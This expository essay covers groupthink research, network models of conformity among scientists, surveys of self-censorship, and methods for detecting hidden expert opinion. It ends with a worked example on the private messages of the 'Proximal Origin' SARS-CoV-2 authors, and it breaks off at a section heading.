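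In Janis's full theory of groupthink, the main condition is cohesion: the members value one another and want to belong. Cohesion is not enough on its own to cause groupthink. The risk grows if the group is cut off from outside experts, its leader promotes a preferred answer, it has no methodical procedure for reaching decisions, or its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also adds to the risk, especially after recent failures and when nobody expects to find a better plan than the leader's. Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink.

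| Symptom | Janis's example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | President Kennedy's advisers assumed they could keep the American role in the invasion secret |
| Explaining away warnings | After each setback in Vietnam, President Johnson's advisers agreed that a little more effort would work |
| Belief in the group's own morality | When a senator voiced misgivings about the invasion, Kennedy moved on to the next item |
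| Stereotypes of opponents | The advisers thought Fidel Castro's forces too weak to defeat a small brigade of exiles |
| Pressure on dissenters | Johnson greeted a doubter as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | The historian Arthur Schlesinger objected to the invasion in a memorandum but hardly spoke up in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and two of his senior ministers held very different assumptions about the plan |
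| "Mindguards" who keep bad news out | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger not to push his objections any further |

Janis thought groupthink mainly distorts belief, because members adopt the group's outlook as their own and suppress their doubts without meaning to. But Schlesinger knew what he thought and kept quiet anyway. Clark McCauley re-examined the historical cases in 1989 and concluded that in two of the six groupthink decisions, on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, members had agreed in public without being privately convinced.

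Janis developed the theory by reading the records of four fiascos, looking for what they had in common, and contrasting them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Case studies like these are a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but they don't test it well. Someone who already knows that a decision failed can usually find an ignored warning or a silent doubter in the minutes, and successful groups may have had just as many.

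Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the attempts to test groupthink properly. In the most rigorous historical study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared accounts of ten government decisions with standard profiles of good and bad group behaviour. They confirmed Janis's classification of his own cases. They also found that groups with flawed structures and procedures tended to push hard for agreement, while cohesion and outside pressure made little difference. President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not fit the groupthink pattern, so groups can fail without groupthink.

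Esser also covered eleven laboratory studies, in which psychologists varied one or two of Janis's conditions while volunteers made a decision in groups. These studies again gave little support to Janis's claim about cohesion. In one, groups with experience of working together censored themselves less than groups without it. A separate analysis pooled nine experiments and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though it did not rule out that cohesion based on liking might do harm in large groups. The evidence on leadership fit Janis's theory better. In several experiments, groups whose leaders pushed a particular answer considered fewer facts and fewer solutions.

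Other reviewers were harsher on groupthink theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. These studies rarely found the full pattern and never confirmed the whole chain from conditions to symptoms to bad decisions. Turner and Pratkanis found it ironic that people had accepted a theory about conformity so uncritically. The management scholar Ramon Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?*, cites an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two of them, and seven relationships ran significantly in the opposite direction.

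Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory of groupthink, while Aldag would abandon it. Either way, the evidence does not support treating friendship among experts as a sign of groupthink. A chair who announces the conclusion at the start is a better-supported warning sign.

### Can a whole field have groupthink?

Allen and Howell (2020), in *Groupthink in Science*, apply the term "groupthink" much more widely than Janis did. Their collection covers peer review, research funding, drug companies and ideology, and they define groupthink as a group's failure to consider alternatives because it wants to show harmony and unity. They usefully draw attention to status, arguing that eminent scientists can come to feel they have earned the right to stop listening. But their definition leaves out most of what made Janis's theory specific. He described small committees that met in person, had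 a leader and had to make a decision under stress. A scientific field has thousands of members who never meet as a group, and many of them would benefit from proving the others wrong.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon has argued that deliberation often harms science because it leads to groupthink and suppresses dissent. *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation* (2014) replies that the consensus in a scientific specialty does not come from deliberation. It argues that research teams are more prone to groupthink when they think up possible solutions than when they evaluate existing proposals, so members should do some of the thinking up alone. *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* likewise rejects both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about deliberation, and examines how small research teams work in practice.

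Calling a whole field's consensus groupthink therefore assumes that it arose much as a committee's decision does. The assumption is more plausible for the few people who draft a joint statement or a prominent commentary, such as the 2020 paper on the origin of SARS-CoV-2. Even then, scientists who share a consensus may have good reason to resist new ideas. Allen and Howell themselves defend some conservatism, because revising central beliefs is disruptive and should require strong evidence. Physicists wanted extraordinary proof of Einstein's general theory of relativity, and they got it in 1919, when observations showed starlight bending around the Sun.

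### Semmelweis and a model of conformity

Explaining conformity among people who never sit on a committee together requires a different kind of theory. The philosophers Weatherall and O'Connor built one in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), starting from the case of the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis.

In 1846 Semmelweis took a post at a maternity clinic in Vienna where student doctors delivered babies. About 10% of the mothers died of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% at the neighbouring clinic, where midwives trained. Even women who gave birth in the street on the way there were less likely to die. In 1847 a colleague cut himself during an autopsy and died of a similar illness, and Semmelweis guessed that the students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from corpses to patients. He made them wash their hands, and deaths fell sharply. Yet other physicians rejected the practice,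 because they took offence at the idea that their hands were unclean and because his theory was very different from what they believed about disease.

The model has a community of scientists, usually ten, who repeatedly choose between two actions. Action A succeeds half the time. Action B, which could stand for handwashing, succeeds slightly more often (55% of the time in the main simulations), but none of the scientists know this at the start.

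Each scientist begins with a random opinion of each action, recorded as two numbers, α and β, that work like tallies of past successes and failures. She expects the action to succeed with probability α/(α+β). In every round she performs her chosen action several times and adds the results to the tally, along with the results of everyone she is linked to. If her tally for action B is 2 successes and 2 failures, she expects it to work 50% of the time. After 4 successes in 5 new trials, her tally is 6 successes and 3 failures, and she expects it to work 67% of the time. These scientists have no motivated reasoning and never distort or hide evidence.

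Weatherall and O'Connor then added a reward for matching one's neighbours. If *a* of a scientist's neighbours performed A in the previous round and *b* of them performed B, she values A at

$$u_A = k(a-b) + \frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_A+\beta_A}$$

and values B in the same way, with *a* and *b* swapped. She then performs whichever action has the higher value. The number *k* sets how much she cares about fitting in.

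Suppose a scientist expects A to work 50% of the time and B 60%, and three of her neighbours perform A while one performs B. If *k* is 0.01, A is worth 0.52 to her and B is worth 0.58, so she follows the evidence and performs B. If *k* is 0.1, A is worth 0.7 and B only 0.4, so she performs A even though she still believes B is better. Her neighbours then don't see the results she would have obtained from B.

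With no conformity, scientists on randomly drawn networks all settled on the better action in 96% of simulations, but with *k* at 0.1 they did so in only 55%. That is close to chance, since scientists who cared only about matching would settle on the better of two actions half the time. When Weatherall and O'Connor offered more options, only one of them better than the rest, communities with strong conformity found it 34% of the time with three options and 19% with five, about as often as random guessing would. Communities without conformity still found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

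The simulations also show that uniform behaviour can hide disagreement. With *k* at 1, everyone performed the same action in 99% of runs, but everyone also believed it was the better one in only about 16%. In the other runs with uniform behaviour, some scientists privately thought the alternative was better.

How much damage conformity did depended on who was linked to whom. The figures below are for strong conformity.

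| Network | Links | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | Each scientist has two neighbours | Better action in 87% of runs |
| Wheel | A ring plus a central scientist linked to everyone | Better action in 57% |
| Random | Each possible link exists with a probability of one half | Better action in 55% |
| Complete | Everyone is linked to everyone | Better action much less often than in the ring |
| Two cliques | Two tightly linked groups joined by a single link | Lasting split between the groups in 25–50% |

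In a ring, a scientist on the border between two camps has one neighbour in each, so the social pressures cancel out and she chooses based on the evidence. The scientist at the centre of a wheel influences everyone but also feels pressure from everyone. In the two cliques, the one person with a link to the other group may learn that B is better and still not switch, in which case her group never sees the results that would persuade them.

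The results depend heavily on the size of *k*. When *k* was 0.1, a majority of one among a scientist's neighbours widened the gap between the two actions by 0.2, four times B's real advantage, so it is not surprising that scientists learned little. When *k* was 0.0005, conformity did almost no harm. Nobody has measured where real scientists fall on this scale, and it probably varies with the question. Conformity also did less damage when B was much better than A, and scientists undid some of the damage when they occasionally acted on their beliefs regardless of their neighbours. In complete networks, combining such experiments with strong conformity could even improve the outcome, because minority views lasted longer. Weatherall and O'Connor treat the general harm from conformity as a robust result, but present findings such as lasting splits only as possibilities.

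Semmelweis's story illustrates the model but is weak evidence for it. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that they cannot know conformity was responsible. Given their theories of disease, his colleagues may have thought his claim so unlikely that his figures did not persuade them, or they may have thought him a crank and distrusted his data. They were offended at being told that their hands were dirty, which suggests they had a stake in the answer, and the model leaves out such stakes. In the model, doctors who saw his results would have come to believe him but carried on as before to conform. But there is little sign that most of them secretly agreed with him.

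Another of Weatherall and O'Connor's cases fits better. In Turkey in the early 1700s, the English aristocrat Lady Mary Wortley Montagu encountered variolation, the practice of deliberately giving someone a mild case of smallpox to make them immune. Her physician, Charles Maitland, oversaw the procedure on her son there and knew that it worked, but back in England he hesitated to perform it in front of his colleagues. The practice spread quickly once Princess Caroline, who was at the centre of a network but whom few people could pressure because of her rank, had two of her daughters variolated in 1722.

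### When less communication helps

Communication can lead a community to the wrong conclusion even if nobody cares about fitting in. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with the model that Weatherall and O'Connor later adapted. In a complete network, everyone sees every result. If a promising new treatment has an unlucky run of trials, everyone drops it at once and nobody collects the data that would have revealed the mistake. In a ring, where people see only their neighbours' results, the unlucky trials reach only a few people at first, and others keep testing the treatment. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

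In 2017, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported that the finding holds only in some settings of the model. Limiting communication helps when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small experiments and two options that are nearly equally good. With larger experiments, misleading runs of results become rare, and free communication saves time while reducing accuracy only slightly. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations with very weak conformity, the complete network did only slightly worse than the others.

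Zollman also argued in 2010 that conformity can help. In that model, each scientist receives one piece of private evidence at the start and can only announce an opinion, so adopting the majority view of one's neighbours pools evidence that nobody can share directly. Weatherall and O'Connor accept the result but think it applies only in special cases, since scientists can usually exchange data and gather more. Which model is more realistic depends on the dispute. A specialist who has seen the data gains little from copying colleagues, but a scientist from a related field who knows only the specialists' opinions may do well to follow the majority.

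### How to read a joint statement

In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon argues that laypeople can and should examine how experts reached a consensus. A joint statement is a good place to start because it usually lists its authors.

Suppose sixty scientists sign a letter calling a hypothesis implausible. Four people drafted it, and eight of the signatories, from three laboratories, had analysed the evidence themselves. The others read the draft and found it convincing. The letter should count as roughly three independent analyses rather than sixty, plus weaker evidence from the other 52 signatories, who might have noticed a glaring error.

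A reader can estimate how much the signatories depend on one another by checking whether they have published together, particularly with the drafters. Many joint papers suggest a cluster like the laboratories in the earlier example. A shared funder is weaker evidence, because a few large agencies pay for much of the research in some fields. It is stronger evidence if the money came through one programme or project that the hypothesis would threaten.

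If the letter's drafters circulated a finished text, each signatory faced a yes-or-no question with colleagues' names already attached, which makes a cascade more likely. Views the signatories published before the letter existed are better evidence of independent judgement. The number of people invited to sign also matters. Sixty signatures from seventy invitations suggest broad agreement, while sixty from two thousand may only show that the organisers could find sixty people who agreed with them. Organisers seldom publish this number, but journalists can ask for it.

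The most informative check is whether the signatories did their own analysis. A reader can search for their earlier papers on the question and see whether the letter cites several studies or relies mainly on one. Even separate analyses share the same flaws if they all use one flawed dataset. Agreement is most persuasive among people who used different data and methods, especially if some of them would have gained from the opposite conclusion.

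## Whether experts say the same in private

Scientists who sign a joint statement are willing to endorse it in front of their colleagues, but some may privately disagree. The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987, pointed out that hiding one's opinion takes more than silence. To seem sincere, a scientist who signs a letter she disagrees with may also have to repeat arguments she doesn't believe.

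### How a field can misjudge its own opinion

Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers in a field privately find an unwelcome hypothesis plausible. At a conference, 20 of them say so, while 54 of the other 60 speak against it. Only 27% of those who speak (20 of 74) support a view that 40% of the field holds. If that discourages more supporters and only 10 speak up the following year, the apparent share falls to 16% (10 of 64). Nobody has changed their mind, but even the supporters now underestimate how many colleagues agree with them. Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance.

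Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. *Now out of Never* (1991) argues that people who hid their dislike of their governments "misled everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed. Once enough of them lost their fear, opposition grew explosively, because each person who spoke out made it safer for the next. If the same can happen in a science, experts may abruptly change what they say about a hypothesis with little new evidence. Kuran also noted that after a revolution people have reason to pretend they always supported it, so an expert's claim to have had private doubts is weak evidence if she makes it only after those doubts have become respectable.

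Over time, claims that experts make in public but doubt in private can become sincere beliefs. Students learn a field from what their teachers say aloud, so if one generation keeps its doubts to itself, the next may never hear them.

Hostility towards dissenters is not reliable evidence of conviction. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) argue that people sometimes enforce a norm they privately reject to show that their own compliance is sincere. They demonstrated this in laboratory experiments, one involving a wine tasting and another an academic text. A scientist who attacks a colleague for entertaining an unwelcome hypothesis may therefore be trying to dispel suspicions about her own views.

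The economist Luca Braghieri studied how social pressure affects what American college students say about sensitive political subjects. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024), he found that they reported different views in public than in private. Orlando, in *Political opinions under pressure*, reports that their public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than their private ones. These percentages may not apply to scientists commenting on their own field, who have more expertise and more at stake.

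People can also misjudge each other's opinions without anyone hiding anything. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) compared actual and perceived public opinion in 11 countries. In seven of them, people underestimated the share of their compatriots who thought climate change was mainly human-caused, by as much as 12 percentage points in Brazil. In the other four they overestimated it, by 17 points in China. Scientists may therefore misjudge opinion in their own field even if no one is intimidated.

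### What psychology professors said anonymously

*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on self-censorship among scientists. The researchers interviewed 41 scholars about which conclusions were taboo in their discipline and chose ten from the answers. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology faculty at 133 American universities to take an anonymous online survey, and 470 answered at least some of it. The professors rated each conclusion on a slider from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They used a second slider to rate how reluctant they would feel to share their beliefs about it openly in a professional setting, such as a conference.

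| Contested conclusion | Average confidence that it is true | Average reluctance to share one's view |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual coercion by men likely evolved because it gave some evolutionary advantage | 53 | 50 |
| Transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence | 54 | 47 |
| Racial bias is not the main reason for higher crime rates among Black than white Americans | 47 | 44 |
| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 43 |
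| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 |
| Genes explain at least 10% of the variance in race differences in intelligence test scores | 29 | 40 |
| Gender bias is not the main reason women are under-represented in science and engineering | 45 | 38 |
| The social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 35 |
| Men and women differ psychologically because of evolution | 66 | 34 |
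| Demographic diversity often worsens performance at work | 21 | 26 |

Clark and colleagues took no position on which of these conclusions are true. The averages hide most of the disagreement. For each of the ten conclusions, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others that it was false. For eight of the ten, the standard deviation was between 28 and 32, close to the figure of about 29 that would result if answers were spread evenly along the whole slider.

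The reluctance figures are average positions on a scale, so 50 does not mean that half the professors held back. Some reported no reluctance and others the maximum. For nine of the ten conclusions, the professors who believed the conclusion were more reluctant to discuss it, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. The exception was discrimination against Black people in academia, where those who *doubted* the claim were more reluctant. Professors on the unpopular side of a question seem to be more reluctant to discuss it, whichever side that is. If so, open discussion makes the popular side look stronger than it is, as in the conference example.

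Tenured professors, who are protected from dismissal, censored themselves about as much as untenured ones, averaging 40.0 on an index of self-censorship compared with 40.6. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because professors most fear their peers' disapproval, which tenure does not prevent. The survey also asked professors how far they would support the same penalties for a scholar who proposed a genetic or evolutionary explanation of racial or gender differences in achievement.

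| Penalty | Average fear of suffering it | Average support for imposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64 | 11 |
| Ostracism | 55 | 15 |
| Insulting labels | 53 | 10 |
| Being fired | 18 | 6 |

The professors may have overestimated how punitive their colleagues were, which would be pluralistic ignorance. They may also have been right to worry, since a few hostile people are enough to start a campaign on social media. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

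The survey also cannot establish how common self-censorship is, because about nine in ten of the professors invited did not respond. The respondents resembled the invited population in age, gender, rank and politics, but people who match on those traits can still differ in how afraid they are. The most frightened may have ignored an email asking about taboos, which would make the true level higher than the survey's figure. Professors with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, which would make it lower. The error could be large. If 60% of the respondents held back on some topic but only 30% of everyone else did, the figure for the whole population would be 33%.

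The answers were also self-reported, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have misrepresented their views or skipped the most sensitive questions. The professors predicted how they would feel at an imaginary conference rather than counting the times they had kept quiet. The survey also told them at the start that their peers had nominated these conclusions as taboo, which may have prompted them to report reluctance. The finding that believers held back more than doubters is more reliable than the averages, because a general tendency to exaggerate would affect both groups.

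Broader surveys give numbers that seem higher. In a national survey of American faculty, 91% said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media, but only 25% said they were very or extremely likely to do so in academic publications. Almost everyone has held back an opinion in a meeting at some point, so the first figure is weak evidence about whether the scientific literature is distorted.

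All of this evidence concerns politically charged subjects. Psychologists who hesitate to discuss race or gender fear offending their colleagues' values, whereas a virologist who hesitates to discuss a laboratory accident might fear for the field's funding. The social penalties may be similar, but nobody has shown that they silence people equally.

### Suppression with good intentions

Scientists sometimes try to stop others from publishing as well. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define censorship as obstructing scientific ideas for reasons other than low quality. People usually attribute it to intolerance or a desire for power. The paper argues that the censors are often scientists themselves, and that they mostly act from three motives:

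- Self-protection: they want to keep their own reputations intact.
- Benevolence towards peers: a supervisor steers a student away from a topic that could end her career.
- Concern for third parties: they expect the finding to harm a vulnerable group.

In an interview with Undark, *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science*, lead author Cory Clark attributes the first motive to scientists' dependence on their peers for publication, jobs, promotion and prizes, which makes a bad reputation among them unusually damaging. The economist Roland Fryer gave an example of the second when he said colleagues had warned him that publishing his findings on police shootings, which showed no racial difference in who was shot, would ruin his career. The third goes back at least to 1948, when researchers surveyed psychologists about Alfred Kinsey's report on sexual behaviour and found that 17% of the men and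 25% of the women wanted it censored, some because they thought it was corrupting the young.

More recent evidence comes from a database kept by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech organisation. It contains 64 cases of scholars targeting their peers' scholarship, nearly all involving concerns about harm. But people who want to suppress a finding have good reason to describe their motives as protective, so the stated concern may not be the real one. The database also covers only cases that became public, so it misses private warnings and papers that were quietly abandoned.

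Clark and colleagues call their paper a perspective and a research agenda, and say they have more questions than answers. They also have a stake, because 24 of the 39 authors were members of Heterodox Academy, which promotes viewpoint diversity in universities (Heterodox Academy, 2023). That is a reason to check their interpretation of the cases, though it doesn't make the interpretation wrong.

If they are right about motives, a reader who looks only for selfishness will miss much of the suppression. An expert may play down an unwelcome hypothesis because she fears that a mob will threaten her colleagues. Even if she is right, the reader learns less about the hypothesis than she knows. Clark grants in the interview that withholding a finding could be laudable if scientists could predict its effects accurately, but she doubts that they can. She and her coauthors disagreed about whether censorship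 is ever the best course.

In *Censorship or inclusion?*, a letter to the journal that published the paper, Darlow and Gray (2024) objected that the paper linked censorship to the growing participation of women and people from diverse backgrounds in academia. Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Darlow and Gray* that explaining a pattern is different from blaming anyone for it, and that they had made no claim about people from diverse backgrounds. The objection had some basis in the case of women, because the original paper lists their growing share of science among the possible reasons for a rise in censorship, though it presents this as an untested hypothesis.

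Darlow and Gray also pointed out that a New Zealand survey, in which 53% of academics said they were not free to state controversial opinions, had a very low response rate. Gray had filed an official complaint about the survey. Clark and colleagues conceded that it might overstate or understate the true percentage.

Darlow and Gray disagreed more deeply with Clark and colleagues about what to do. According to the reply, Darlow and Gray's letter held that censorship was necessary to prevent harm, but would become unnecessary if vulnerable communities took an active part in research about themselves. Clark and colleagues called such a requirement impractical, and noted that no data compare the harm censorship prevents with the harm it causes. Without such data, neither side has shown that it is right, whether about scientists overreacting or about suppression protecting people. Community involvement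 might well improve research, but it would not reveal whether specialists were hiding their views.

### How to ask without exposing anyone

An anonymous survey is the simplest way to find out whether experts say the same in private. It suits large fields and views that would be embarrassing but not ruinous to admit, and it is the easiest method to combine with follow-up questions. Researchers can usefully assign some experts at random to answer anonymously and others to answer under their names. The difference between the two groups' answers estimates how much experts adjust what they say for an audience.

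Anonymity can fail in a small field, where age, sex and speciality may be enough to identify someone. For this reason, Clark and colleagues promised to remove demographic details before releasing their data. They also suggested handing out unmarked paper forms at conferences and collecting them in sealed envelopes, because professors may not trust an online survey.

**List experiments** hide each person's answer even from the researcher. Imagine that a survey randomly divides virologists into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements about science policy, and each member reports how many she agrees with, but not which. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one: "A laboratory accident probably started this epidemic." The first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.45. Because chance decided who went into which group, the two should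 agree with the harmless statements equally often, so the extra agreement must come from the sensitive one:

$$2.45 - 2.10 = 0.35$$

An estimated 35% of virologists therefore think an accident was the probable cause. If only 15% say so when asked directly, the other 20%, more than half of those who hold the view, are concealing it.

List experiments are imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. With 470 participants, as in the psychology survey, and a standard deviation of 1 in the numbers they report, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. If the estimate is 35%, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 53%, and the lower end is close to the 15% who admitted it. A margin of 5 points would require about 6,100 participants, more than the number of psychologists whom Clark and colleagues invited. List experiments are therefore best for large professions and for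 views that people would deny even in an anonymous survey. They estimate a share for the group and cannot identify what any individual thinks.

List experiments can also mislead. A virologist who agrees with all five statements would reveal her view on the sensitive one by answering "five", so she may say "four" instead. To prevent this, researchers try to choose harmless statements so that hardly anyone agrees with all of them. The sensitive statement may also change how people read the others, in which case the subtraction no longer isolates agreement with the sensitive one. When Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed thirty years of list experiments in 2020, mostly on political subjects, they estimated that direct questions were typically off by less than ten percentage points. The 20-point gap in the example would be unusually large.

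**The Bayesian truth serum**, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, gives people a reason to be honest. Each expert answers a question and also predicts what share of her colleagues will give each answer. She earns a higher score if her answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average is a geometric mean, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people's tendency to think a view is more common if they hold it themselves. This is reasonable, since a person's own opinion is some evidence of what similar people think.

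Suppose experts who find a hypothesis plausible expect 30% of the field to agree, while those who find it implausible expect only 10% to call it plausible. If both groups know this about each other, each expert can work out how she would score.

| Her real view | Share she expects to answer "plausible" | Average prediction she expects | Her expected score for "plausible" | Her expected score for "implausible" |
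|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 30% | 14% | +0.77 | −0.18 |
| Implausible | 10% | 11% | −0.11 | +0.03 |

Each expert does better by telling the truth. An expert who finds the hypothesis plausible expects the doubters to underestimate how many people share her view, so she expects that view to be more common than people predict.

The survey May cites on questionable research practices among psychologists used this method. Some participants were told that answers the formula rated as honest would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Both figures are small, but the difference suggests that people hide some things even in ordinary anonymous surveys.

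The truth serum is most useful when researchers can pay for honesty and nobody can check the answers, as with opinions about an unresolved hypothesis. Comparing the predictions with the answers also shows whether scientists misjudge opinion in their field. But few participants will follow the mathematics, so most have to take the researchers' word that honesty pays. A small reward will not persuade someone who fears for her career and doubts that the survey is anonymous. The theory also assumes a large group whose members draw similar conclusions from their own opinions, and participants can defeat the method by coordinating their answers.

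None of these methods can detect a bias in what virologists sincerely believe.

### Reading leaked and disclosed messages

Experts' private messages sometimes become public through a leak, a lawsuit or a freedom-of-information request. Such messages are easy to misread, but they can be better evidence than a survey because the experts wrote them at the time and did not expect outsiders to read them.

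Whoever released the messages may have chosen the most damaging ones. A leaker might, for example, search 10,000 emails and publish the worst 20. If every group that was hiding its views would have written at least one email that bad, and 90% of honest groups would have too, then finding one has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. It is weak evidence that the group was hiding its views, however shocking it looks. To judge such an email, a reader needs to know how many messages exist, who selected them and whether the surrounding conversation is available. Official disclosures are usually less selective, but they also depend on which search terms the investigators used and what the lawyers removed.

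In 2009 someone released more than a thousand emails taken from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. In one of them, a scientist described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which had stopped tracking measured temperatures after about 1960. He had replaced those estimates with thermometer readings on a graph. Many readers wrongly thought he was concealing a fall in global temperatures. An independent review cleared the scientists of dishonesty but called the graph misleading because it did not explain the substitution.

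Scientists also joke, exaggerate and think aloud in private. Someone who writes "this looks engineered to me" may be stating a settled opinion or trying out an idea for a colleague to criticise. The remark is more likely to be her settled opinion if she repeats it to several people, gives reasons, attaches a probability or acts on it, for example by commissioning an analysis. Private messages have an audience too, so a junior researcher writing to the head of her laboratory may be no franker than she would be in print.

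Dates matter most when a message contradicts a publication. An expert might write on 1 March that an outbreak more likely than not began with a laboratory accident, then publish a paper on 20 March calling that implausible. If new data arrived on 10 March and her messages discuss why they persuaded her, she probably just changed her mind. If nothing arrived except a warning from a funder, the change is suspicious. If she tells a friend on 25 March that she still thinks an accident likely, the paper misrepresented her view. Dates matter in the same way for the messages that Kristian Andersen and his colleagues exchanged before and after publishing "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in 2020.

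Many contradictions between an expert's private and public statements are matters of degree, so it helps to turn both statements into rough probabilities before comparing them. An expert who privately gives a hypothesis a 20% chance can consistently call it "unlikely" in public, but not "ruled out". If the probabilities match, the charge that she hid her real opinion fails, and any remaining case for bias has to rest on how she treated the evidence.

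## A worked example: the origin of COVID-19

Few scientists' private messages have become public in as much detail as those about "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", a short paper on the virus that causes COVID-19. *Nature Medicine* published it on 17 March 2020. Its authors were Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research in California, Andrew Rambaut of the University of Edinburgh, Ian Lipkin of Columbia University, Eddie Holmes of the University of Sydney and Robert Garry of Tulane University. All except Lipkin discussed the work on Slack, a workplace chat service. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives released many of their messages in 2023, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who champions the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory, released more in July 2026.

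The messages are good evidence about whether the authors said what they thought, but poor evidence about where the virus came from, because the authors had no special access to the records of Wuhan's laboratories and markets.

### What the authors suspected

The virus enters cells using its spike protein, which contains a furin cleavage site, a short stretch where the enzyme furin can cut the protein. This cut makes it easier for the virus to infect human cells. Nobody had found such a site in the virus's close relatives. The outbreak had also begun in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected bat coronaviruses and reported in January 2020 that the genome of one of them, RaTG13, was 96% identical to the new virus's.

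A laboratory origin could mean at least three different things:

- Engineering: someone inserted the furin site into a bat virus.
- Culture: the virus acquired the site by mutation while researchers grew it in cells or animals.
- Infection from a wild sample: a researcher caught an unaltered virus while collecting or handling it.

On 1 February 2020 Andersen and Holmes presented their concerns on a conference call to a group that included Anthony Fauci, who ran the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID); Francis Collins, who ran its parent body, the NIH; and Jeremy Farrar, who ran the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder. Two virologists on the call, Ron Fouchier and Christian Drosten, argued strongly against the idea that the virus had been engineered.

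*Visual timeline*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the Proximal Origin authors, arranges the House documents by date. *The authors of the Proximal Origin paper didn't speak their mind*, a forum thread in which most participants defend them, adds a message from April. Together, the two sources let readers compare what the authors told each other with what they told outsiders.

| Date in 2020 | Among themselves | To outsiders |
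|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Andersen calls an accidental escape "highly likely"; Garry can't think of "a plausible natural scenario" for the furin site | |
| 4 February | | Andersen tells a group at the US National Academies that the data "conclusively" show nobody engineered the virus |
| 5 February | Andersen and Garry lean towards culture | |
| Mid-February | Andersen remarks that Senator Tom Cotton, who suspected the Wuhan laboratory, "isn't totally wrong" | The authors post a draft that largely dismisses a laboratory origin |
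| 20 February | Rambaut swings "day by day" between a laboratory escape and a natural origin | |
| 24 February | Holmes is "very strongly in favour of a natural origin" | |
| 25 February | Rambaut notes that infection from a wild sample remains possible, but "we shouldn't even mention it" | |
| 17 March | | The paper appears: "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible" |
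| 16 April | Andersen is "still not fully convinced that no culture was involved" | |

### Evidence that changed their minds

In a June 2021 post, Andersen said the group had seriously considered a laboratory leak until new data, analyses and discussions led them to their published conclusion. He has called the episode "a clear example of the scientific process", according to FactCheck.org's article *Paul Distorts Fauci's Diary Entry About COVID-19 and Wet Market* (2026). The Australian Academy of Science made a similar defence in 2023, warning against comparing early thoughts with later conclusions and assuming that pressure explained the difference.

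Much of the record supports them. On 24 February Holmes shared unpublished data on a bat virus called RmYN02, which appeared to have an insertion where SARS-CoV-2 has its furin site. The insertion was not a working furin site, and Rambaut doubted that the two were related, but it suggested that such insertions happen in nature. Andersen concluded privately that the need for an unnatural explanation was "much diminished", and Holmes changed his mind outright.

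A change that large can be reasonable, even within days and without pressure from anyone. Suppose a scientist gives a laboratory origin a prior probability of 10%, and at first thinks the furin site is ten times more probable if the virus came from a laboratory than if it evolved in the wild. Her estimate then rises to 53%. When she learns that insertions occur naturally at that spot, she lowers the ratio to two, and her estimate falls to 18%.

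Coronaviruses from pangolins, scaly mammals that traffickers sell for food and medicine, played a similar role. The part of the viruses' spike that binds to cells closely resembled the same part of SARS-CoV-2, so it showed that nature could produce this feature, whether or not pangolins had anything to do with the outbreak. This weakens U.S. Right to Know's objection that the authors publicly credited these viruses with changing their minds, although the messages show that they found the viruses only about 90% similar to SARS-CoV-2 and too distant to be its ancestor.

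In February, Andersen wrote that he hoped for more pangolin sequences because they could be critical evidence against culture, the explanation he was "still leaning towards". He therefore had a directional goal in Kunda's sense, and it ran against his own belief at the time. But when the sequences arrived without a furin site, he and his co-authors did not read the answer they wanted into them, and admitted to each other that the sequences were a disappointment.

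### Where the paper went beyond their evidence

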